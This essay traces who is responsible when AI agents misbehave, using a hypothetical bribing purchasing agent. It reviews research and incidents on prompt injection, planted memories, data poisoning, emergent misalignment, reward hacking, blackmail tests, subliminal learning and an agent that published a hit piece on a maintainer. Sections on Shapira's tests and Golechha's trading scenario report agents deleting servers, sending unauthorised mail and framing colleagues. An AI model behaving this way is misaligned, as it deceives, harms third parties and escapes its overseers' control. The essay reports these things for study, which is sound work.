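Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching a model when to offer a bribe may take more than 250 documents. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, the number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. They also found that further training on clean text could slowly weaken a planted behaviour. An investigator who tests a later version of the model might therefore see less of it than the victim did.

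### Instructions from outsiders

The purchasing agent reads suppliers' quotations, web pages and incoming mail, and any of these could contain text meant to redirect it. Ezell and colleagues treat this interference, known as prompt injection, as one of the main things to check for after an incident. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over anything the model reads while working. But Shapira and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably verify who an instruction came from, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Their agents refused many attempts to plant instructions, but not all.

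This means there are many more possible suspects. A competitor might want to involve the tubing supplier in a scandal, or someone at the supplier might want the fee. To find out who was responsible, the firm would need a copy of everything the agent read before it made the offer, saved at the time, because an outsider can change or delete a web page afterwards. Even that copy might show only which page or email address the instruction came from.

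Outside text can also cause trouble when nobody planted it. A week after the July posts, Willison (2025) relayed xAI's explanation that the new Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and sometimes took its answer from a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The people who had shared the meme were mostly making fun of Grok and had no reason to expect it to use the meme in an answer.

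Even when a malicious outsider is found, other people may also be at fault. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent deleted its owner's mail server because someone else had asked it for help. They ask whether the fault lies with that person, with the owner who had not set up access controls, with the developers who gave the agent unrestricted control of its computer, or with the company that trained the model. They leave the question open and note that psychologists, philosophers and lawyers would approach it differently.

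### Planted memories

An instruction is particularly easy to overlook when it has been in an agent's memory for weeks. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent's memory came to include text that an outsider controlled. The agent later tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. It also shared the text with another agent without being asked. Someone who read only the conversation just before one of these acts might have found little to explain it.

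Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a web page that plants a recommendation for a cloud provider in an AI assistant's memory. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends the provider to a finance chief who has forgotten the page, and the company commits millions to it. The provider is fictitious, but Microsoft says it has observed numerous real attempts of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*, the planted entries can affect later conversations on unrelated subjects without users realising that anyone has altered the memory.

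The finance chief would take this for a fault in the model, and an engineer could easily make the same mistake. If she repeats the question with the assistant's memory attached, she may get the same recommendation every time and conclude that the model is biased. If she tries a fresh copy with no memory, the recommendation may disappear, and she may conclude that the first answer was a fluke. She needs to run both tests and then restore the memories a few at a time until the recommendation returns.

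The memory an investigator finds may not match its source, because agents summarise what they store, combine it with other notes and sometimes turn it into rules for later use. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that people who inspect only the original event and the final behaviour can miss a change in between. The investigator therefore needs to know when each memory was first written, what the agent was reading at the time, and how the wording has changed since. Without that history, the furniture firm might find the note "consulting fees work well with this supplier" and be unable to tell whether a colleague dictated it, an outsider planted it, or the agent came up with it after reading six months of the department's email.

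## How can an innocuous instruction lead to misconduct?

Suppose the furniture firm searches the system prompt, the buyer's messages, the agent's memory and the incoming mail, and finds nothing about fees. The only suspicious line is the head of purchasing's instruction to do whatever it takes to beat last year's price. She meant longer negotiations and more quotations. A human buyer would probably have understood that, so the investigator has to ask why the model acted as if her words covered bribery.

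The laboratory's training may have caused the misconduct, even if nobody there wanted a model that bribes people. Engineers can only score what they can measure, and the score may favour behaviour they didn't want. For example, rewarding a model for getting low prices can favour bribery. A habit that training rewarded in one setting can also spread to settings that nobody considered, so a model that learned to cheat on programming exercises might later cheat in business.

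Training also assigns credit imprecisely. In one common method of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. Suppose four negotiations score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, so the average is 0.65. The program makes every step of the last negotiation more likely, including a "fee" that the agent mentioned in passing, even if the discount came from good bargaining. Over thousands of negotiations, such accidents tend to cancel out, but a slight, consistent preference in the scoring adds up, and it may be too small for anyone to notice in a single score.

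### How OpenAI traced its goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a preference of this kind led its models from GPT-5.1 onwards to put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI first counted them in November 2025, when researchers were checking ChatGPT's verbal tics after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, but this didn't look especially alarming at the time.

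Goblins became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI's staff checked which users were seeing them. The "Nerdy" personality, one of several that ChatGPT users could choose, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response there as in other responses. If the models had picked up an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly. The Nerdy system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor, and the part that OpenAI has published doesn't mention goblins.

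The prompt explained only some of this, because the habit kept growing from one model to the next. So the researchers examined training, using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward that engineers had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

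But OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, and the model also mentioned goblins without it. The researchers tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates had risen by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers as examples for fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

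OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with a Nerdy personality, so someone who examined only the finished model would have had no reason to suspect that the personality was involved.

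The trace is convincing, but not quite proof. The direct test would have been to retrain a model without the Nerdy reward, which OpenAI doesn't report doing. The trace also ends at a reward rather than a person, although OpenAI could presumably look up who designed the reward.

Even this much required records that only OpenAI had. Its researchers knew which personality had produced each response, and they could compare scores from one reward, measure the habit during training and search the fine-tuning examples. It also helped that "goblin" is an easy word to count. A laboratory that wanted to trace the bribe would have to recognise every consulting fee, gift and paid trip, then separate the corrupt ones from the innocent ones.

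### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's own staff designed the Nerdy reward, but in an earlier case users supplied part of the reward without knowing what they were teaching the model. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

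The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that its changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Everyone who pressed the thumbs-up button helped train the model, but no single rating can have made much difference, and a user who approved of a kind answer had done nothing wrong.

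The ratings may not have been enough to cause the misconduct by themselves. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the misconduct in combination. An engineer who removed them one at a time could therefore have run into the same trouble as with the memoirs and the emails. The company didn't have to work out which changes were responsible to end the misconduct, because it still had the previous version and could restore it in about a day.

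### Bad lessons that spread

The rewards had favoured goblins and flattery, but training can also produce misconduct that looks nothing like the training examples. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

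According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the model gave such answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Models trained on only 500 different examples changed little. The apparent purpose of the code mattered too. In a version of the experiment where the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment.

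Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got a similar result at OpenAI with wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong advice about cars for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and people who check training data are more likely to miss the subtle errors.

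To find out why this happens, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after the training. From 2.1 million features they picked out ten that strongly controlled the misconduct, including one they called a "toxic persona". Amplifying this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The likely explanation is that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that training on bad answers strengthened a nasty one. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. A score contains too little information to describe a whole character, so the character was probably there already.

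If this is right, an investigator who searches the fine-tuning data for the misconduct itself may find nothing. Suppose the software company had fine-tuned the purchasing agent on letters in which buyers invented rival offers. None of the letters mentions a fee, but they might strengthen the agent's tendency to act like a dishonest buyer, and dishonest buyers sometimes pay bribes. The company's staff chose the letters, but the agent learned how dishonest buyers behave from the writing of novelists and court reporters the staff had never met.

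The misconduct can also depend on small details of the request. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

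They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mix and a system prompt asked for answers in a programming format, it gave them 22.3 per cent of the time. Retraining may hide such a problem without removing it. Wang and colleagues had fully suppressed emergent misalignment with 200 harmless examples, but Dubiński and colleagues could still trigger it with code-related cues after 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Rewording the buyer's request could remove such a cue, just as it could remove a planted phrase.

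Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces it but finds that it depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that it may partly reflect how researchers build their datasets and tests. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. Respectively, 5.88 and 4.52 per cent of their coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.01 per cent in an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code.

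Either harmless data can corrupt a model, or the tests misclassify some odd answers as malicious. Misclassification probably accounts for some of the low rates, but it is less likely to explain Wang and colleagues' results, because they used a stricter grader and read samples of the answers themselves.

Models also differ greatly in how much their behaviour changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight openly released models and finds virtually no change in Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma 4-31B changed by only 0.079 on average across behaviours, but by 0.425 on deception. All eight became less coherent, so some of the apparent misconduct may be a loss of ability. An expert witness who had seen emergent misalignment in GPT-4o could therefore say little about the purchasing agent until she had tested the model inside it.

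### Cheating that spreads

Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose, but a laboratory can produce some by accident if it sets tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Engineers often score programming exercises by running the model's program against automatic tests. The model can pass by writing a program that works, but it may also be able to pass with one that quits before the tests begin. Passing the second way is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the people who designed the scoring did not intend.

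In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether this kind of cheating leads to other misconduct. They told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents in its training text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that came from Anthropic's real training and could be beaten with these hacks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the study as finding that models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to subvert oversight.

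Outsiders can't repeat that experiment exactly without Anthropic's training system and Claude's weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with openly released models. Their models learned to hack fairly consistently, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its AI trading if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules. It can then invent a violation. A model called Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 65 per cent of runs.

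Olmo 7B framed the colleague in 65 per cent of runs, but its average over all six tests was only 12.8 per cent, and a comparison model that had no chance to hack also drifted slightly towards misconduct. A second copy of Olmo 7B, differing only in the random seed used in training, framed the colleague in 39 per cent of runs, so nobody's decision explains the gap. Wang and colleagues had earlier found no broad misconduct after reward hacking on real programming tasks, but they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

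Jose and Stastny, at Redwood Research, got clearer results with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest program would fail. The model learned to cheat almost every time, and its behaviour elsewhere got worse as the cheating increased. When they added a line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but otherwise behaved much like models that had never learned to cheat. Researchers call adding such a line inoculation prompting.

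The remedy isn't reliable. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it in their models. Dubiński and colleagues found in fine-tuning experiments that a prompt resembling the inoculating line could later set off the misconduct, even if the prompt meant the opposite. Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare their model with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, which suggested the precaution had worked, but after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that weren't trained on the documents.

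When inoculation works, adding one sentence to the training prompt keeps a model that cheats on its exercises from misbehaving elsewhere. If the laboratory leaves that sentence out, the omission is a but-for cause of the wider misconduct. An investigator could read every document in the training records and still miss this cause, because it is the absence of a sentence.

### MJ Rathbun

An operator's instructions can also lead to misconduct they don't ask for, and operators usually know much less about training than a laboratory does. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. It was responding to a task labelled as a good first issue (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands any new code. As Shambaugh recounts in *An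 AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". It later apologised.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on their own computer. Users don't have to register their agents, so Shambaugh had no practical way to find out who ran this one. He publicly asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and to share the agent's instructions. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

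OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) reports that the default version includes advice such as "have opinions" and "private things stay private". The version that the operator shared, which Shambaugh reproduces, began by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and call things out, and a section headed "Don't stand down" with the advice "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file had no instruction to attack anyone, and it had instructions not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, but it described everything else as "fair game".

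The operator claimed to have given the agent little supervision beyond short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently leaving out a "not". Taken literally, those words contradict the rest of the account. A likely typing error is weak evidence, but nobody can check the account itself.

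Shambaugh plotted the agent's public activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours into this period. The pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could still have sent a message telling it what to do. In a later post, Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had only pretended to be an agent. These are one victim's estimates, but he gives evidence for and against each explanation.

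Even if the agent did act alone, it is unclear who wrote the lines that may have led to its misconduct. Spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a human author. But the file also contained an invitation for the agent to update it, and some of the other lines read like AI writing. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and might have picked up ideas there.

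Shambaugh got a confession of sorts and what appears to be the whole instruction file, SOUL.md, but he still couldn't say whether a person, the agent's own editing or something it had read was mainly responsible. A dated history of the file would settle much of this, and a complete log of the operator's messages would settle most of the rest. An investigator would also want to know which model wrote the post. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

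### What could they have foreseen?

Nobody designing a playful personality for ChatGPT would have predicted a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI could have predicted that a reward for style would favour some verbal habits, and that reusing the model's answers would spread them. But a harmless habit hardly justifies an expensive search for it in advance. OpenAI gained new tools for auditing its models from the investigation, so it would have less of an excuse if a similar reward led to worse behaviour.

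Sycophancy was much easier to foresee. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other tests and a small user trial looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. Its managers may not have known exactly what would go wrong, but they had been warned about this kind of problem.

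Emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it, so it would be harsh to blame a developer for overlooking it in 2024. A developer who fine-tunes a model on insecure code or bad advice today no longer has that excuse. Developers still can't predict which model will be affected or what the misconduct will look like, but they can test for it, using some prompts that resemble the training examples. *Position* presents a harder case, because a developer who trains a model on harmless preferences gets no warning from the data. Reward hacking gives an earlier warning, because engineers can see that a program has passed by quitting before the tests begin, and Anthropic's results give them a reason to treat this as more than a nuisance.

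The head of purchasing could hardly be expected to know this research, but she could have known that "whatever it takes" sets no limits and that an agent writing to suppliers unsupervised might offend or mislead one of them. She could also easily have required a colleague to approve any unusual payment, without understanding why a model might offer one.

The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun had some warning of trouble. One commentator whom Shambaugh quotes calls the agent's instruction file "very tame", which is fair if it means that nobody could have read the file and predicted an attack on a particular programmer. But the operator had also given the agent a blog, told it to answer people without asking first, and let it publish without review. Someone was likely to reject its code eventually, and if the operator wrote "Don't stand down", an angry reply was a fairly obvious risk. If the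 agent wrote that line itself, the operator's mistake was to let it rewrite its own instructions without checking them. Once the agent had published its attack, the operator no longer had to predict the harm, but still kept the agent running for another six days.

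## How can a system learn misconduct from material nobody meant as a lesson?

Suppose the head of purchasing had written a system prompt telling the agent to bargain politely and keep to the law, and nobody had fine-tuned the model on dishonest letters, but the agent offered the consulting fee anyway. It may have picked up the idea from text that people had written for someone else.

Hu added trainers to the people usually suspected of responsibility, and that category is wide enough to include such people. A novelist trains a model when she describes how a builder bribes a planning officer. So does a screenwriter, or a buyer who jokes about gifts in a conversation that ends up online. They don't know that they are training anything or who else is contributing, so none of them could have checked how their contributions would combine. Most of them have done nothing wrong. The novelist's builder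 may go to prison in the last chapter, and a court reporter who explains how a kickback worked is doing his job.

The developer has copies of the training text but often doesn't know who wrote it, because much of the internet is anonymous or copied from somewhere else. Nobody could read it all, either. Even a small research model may train on 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need nearly 3,000 years to get through them.

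### Two older cases

People passed their biases on to computers by accident long before language models existed. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, who worked at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to screen applicants. He studied how the selection panel graded them and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the panel's. The application form didn't mention race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and it marked down women and applicants from ethnic minorities. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 medical editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview for this reason alone. The editorial stresses that the program only reflected bias that was already there.

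The panel members had not meant to teach a computer anything. Unlike the novelist, they were at fault, because they had discriminated against real applicants. But it would have been hopeless to trace one rejected applicant's score to one panel member, since the program had copied the pattern in all their decisions together.

It was much easier to show that the program discriminated. In *A Racist Episode* (2020), Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, recalls passing an open door in November 1986 and seeing an administrator, William Evans, using the program. He asked Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the entry to a non-white woman, the score was 37. Low scores were good, so the man would have got an interview and the woman would not. The test took moments because sex and ethnicity were separate entries, and the program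 always gave the same score for the same entries. An AI purchasing agent has no separate entry for tolerating bribery, so an engineer could not switch that trait off to run a similar test.

The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated discrimination, found the school guilty without having to divide the blame among the panel. It also criticised staff who had used the program without knowing what it contained, and those who knew and kept quiet. Evans had raised the problem in 1984, but his manager told him to keep it confidential, Collier reports. A minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the findings and changed its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988).

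In 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler in less than a day. Microsoft wanted Tay to learn from chatting with the public, and made the mistake of letting strangers train it. Some users deliberately taught it the worst things they could think of, much like people who plant documents in training data, while others were only chatting. Microsoft presumably had a record of which accounts sent what, so it could have found the culprits more easily than anyone could find the people who wrote the text in a pretraining corpus.

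### Do stories about bad AI make bad AI?

A model acting as an AI assistant can draw on everything in its training data about how AI systems behave, and much of that describes systems that lie, scheme or refuse to be switched off. Some researchers have therefore worried that writing about dangerous AI helps produce it. A proper test requires training models from scratch on different text, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did in *Alignment Pretraining*.

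Researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out text about AI and text that portrayed other intelligent non-human characters negatively. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, stories and lecture transcripts, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one set of documents AI systems misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and in the other they behaved well.

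The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with one good and one bad course of action. They had written synthetic documents about situations similar to some of the scenarios. They wrote none for the rest, to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
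|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results are good evidence that text about AI affects how a model behaves, but weaker evidence that stories about villainous machines cause the bad behaviour. Adding such documents raised the rate of bad choices by only 6 points, from 45 to 51 per cent, and not at all in the other scenarios. Both figures are close to the 50 per cent expected from a model choosing at random. The filter lowered the rate, but it removed favourable and neutral text about AI as well as hostile text.

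Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning, which included training on pairs of better and worse answers. When they also prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.

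Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a single advanced chip, too much for the researchers to repeat the runs and see how much the results varied by chance. That computing went into one comparison between whole categories of text, using models much smaller than the one inside the purchasing agent. Nobody is going to retrain a model to find out what it would have done without one particular novel.

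### Where the blackmail came from

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. In one scenario, the model reads a fictional organisation's email and learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

Anthropic's researchers considered three explanations for why their Claude 4 models misbehaved in tests when nobody had told them to. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, the model might have generalised badly from the rest of its training, or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety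 training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model was working as an agent with tools. The researchers think it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go, a pattern it most likely learned from science fiction.

In a related test about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a random name, which fits the idea that it was playing a character from somewhere else. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Training on a large set that combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

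This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish where the behaviour came from. A course in business ethics might reform a corrupt buyer whether he learned bribery from his father or from a sales manual. To show that science fiction was a but-for cause, Anthropic would have to train a model without it and run the tests again. Kutasov and colleagues also argue that reward-based training did not cause the misconduct, because further reinforcement learning improved the models' behaviour. However, that experiment used training meant to make models harmless, so it is weak evidence about whether earlier training on other tasks, such as programming, had contributed.

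Anthropic's announcement on X was simpler than its research. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying it believed "the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil". The company added that its later training hadn't made the behaviour worse or better. Futurism's *Blame Game* took this as Anthropic blaming humanity for what its product did.

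That criticism is a little unfair to the research, which puts Anthropic's own omission at the centre, but it does show how easily people hear a statement about causes as an excuse. If Anthropic is right, the blackmail would not have happened without both the stories and the gap in training, so each was a but-for cause. The people who wrote the stories could not have known about the gap or closed it, but Anthropic could close it and later did.

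### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. Unlike in the previous cases, someone who searched the training data would find no text connected with the misconduct. The study later appeared in *Nature*, according to Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. In a system prompt, researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves owls. The teacher then writes lists of numbers, and the researchers throw out anything that mentions the trait. They fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the prompt about owls, but when the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it chooses owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model. Teachers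 trained to misbehave pass on their misconduct in a similar way.

This probably happens because the prompt about owls slightly changes how often the teacher produces each digit. Training adjusts the student's weights to favour the same digits, and because the two models started out identical, that adjustment can also make the student favour owls. To a person, the lists would look like any other lists of numbers.

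Training text can pass on a preference even when an inspector can read and understand every sentence. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models reword sentences such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." They kept only the versions that another model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for keeping the original meaning, and they removed any that contained words connected with the animal being tested. A student model trained on 10,000 of these sentences from a teacher that favored dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles but only two or three for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls could have been chance.

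The effect was nearly as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. One called dolphins "vicious bullies". A teacher that preferred dolphins reworded a thousand such complaints, and its students still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points. An inspector who read every line would have wrongly concluded that the data might put a model off dolphins. The preference lies in how often the teacher picks one harmless wording over another across thousands of sentences, so no single sentence shows it.

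A computer can count such choices, but it needs something to compare them with. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, collected more than 24,000 answers from each teacher and compared them with answers from a neutral version of the same model. A teacher with a preference for slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly more often than the neutral version did. When the researchers banned that, it wrote too many 3s in the third place, and when they banned those, it wrote too many 8s there. A new telltale pattern appeared after a ban in 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format. When they banned all digits, a teacher with a preference for snails wrote "Snail", and after they banned the word, it wrote "snai".

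The widest ban Kim and Choi tried cut what a student learned to a quarter of what it had been, even though it left most of the difference between two teachers' character frequencies in place. They also halved the effect without banning anything, by altering the small part of the teacher that put the trait into its output. But this requires access to the teacher while it is producing the data, and an investigator usually arrives much later.

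Subliminal learning also occurs only under fairly narrow conditions. The clearest results come from a teacher and student that are copies of the same model, and Gisler and colleagues call the evidence for transfer between different models mixed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in openly released models the effect depends on LoRA, a popular and inexpensive fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the original weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Llama 3.1, one of the models they tested, didn't show it at all.

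The system prompt mattered just as much. In one test, the model Qwen originally named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9 per cent of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4 per cent of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. That seems right for the models they could examine, but Cloud's most consistent results, like all of Gisler's, came from models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

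Nobody has shown that a tendency to offer bribes can pass from one model to another in this way, but it might happen if the laboratory had an older model write thousands of sample letters to suppliers, deleted every letter that mentioned a payment, and fine-tuned a sister model on the rest. OpenAI could find the goblins in its reused answers by searching for the word, but a search would not help here because the staff would already have deleted the letters it could find. They would do better to test the older model for dishonesty before using its letters, and for that they would need a record of which model wrote them.

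### What an agent picks up at work

The purchasing agent may also have learned about consulting fees after the firm started using it. It had been reading the department's email for six months, and perhaps in March somebody wrote, "Thanks for looking after Pavel, he'll see us right on the tubing." The writer was thanking a colleague, not instructing the agent. If the agent saved a note that Pavel responds well to favours, the note might change its next message to him without any change to its weights.

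This kind of passive observation is much easier to trace than the kind that happens in training. The trainers are a few dozen people who emailed one department, and their messages have names and dates. The effect is also confined to the firm's own agent. A habit in the weights would turn up in other customers' agents if they use the same model, so the firm could ask the software company whether anybody else has complained.

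It could also rerun the negotiation on a fresh copy of the agent, as it would to look for a planted memory, this time cutting off the mailbox too. But the engineer should leave the system prompt unchanged. If she removes it as well, a habit from training may disappear with it, as most of Qwen's preference for wolves did, and she might then blame the head of purchasing for a prompt that was proper.

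Tracing misconduct becomes harder if the supplier also uses an agent. If the supplier's agent mentions that "arrangements" are customary, the furniture firm's agent may save this as a fact about the trade and repeat it to another company's agent next week. The person who first spread the idea could work for a company the furniture firm has never dealt with, and each firm would have only its own part of the exchange.

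The two kinds of learning can also combine. If the software company later fine-tunes its product on customers' correspondence, the remark about Pavel could pass from one agent's memory into the weights that all the agents share. It would then be about as hard to trace as a sentence from a novel in the training data.

Hu suggests that holding robots criminally liable might encourage the people who interact with them to police themselves. Staff in a purchasing department, for example, might write more careful emails if they knew that an agent was learning from them. But the prospect of liability can hardly influence novelists who died before their books were used as training data.

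### Is the developer answerable for the data it chose?

If the writers are mostly blameless, the developer who collected their work is the obvious party to turn to. The developer decides which text to use, what to filter out and what to add. It is also the only party that can see the whole collection, and it profits from the result. St George's could not excuse itself by saying that the program had merely copied its staff, and the Commission expected the people who used the program to find out what was in it.

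Evidence is also growing that developers can counter bad influences without reading all the training material. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1 per cent of training, the finished model chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when they used such documents throughout. The documents lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points on average. A measure with so small a drawback starts to look like one of the reasonable precautions that Gless and colleagues expect people to take.

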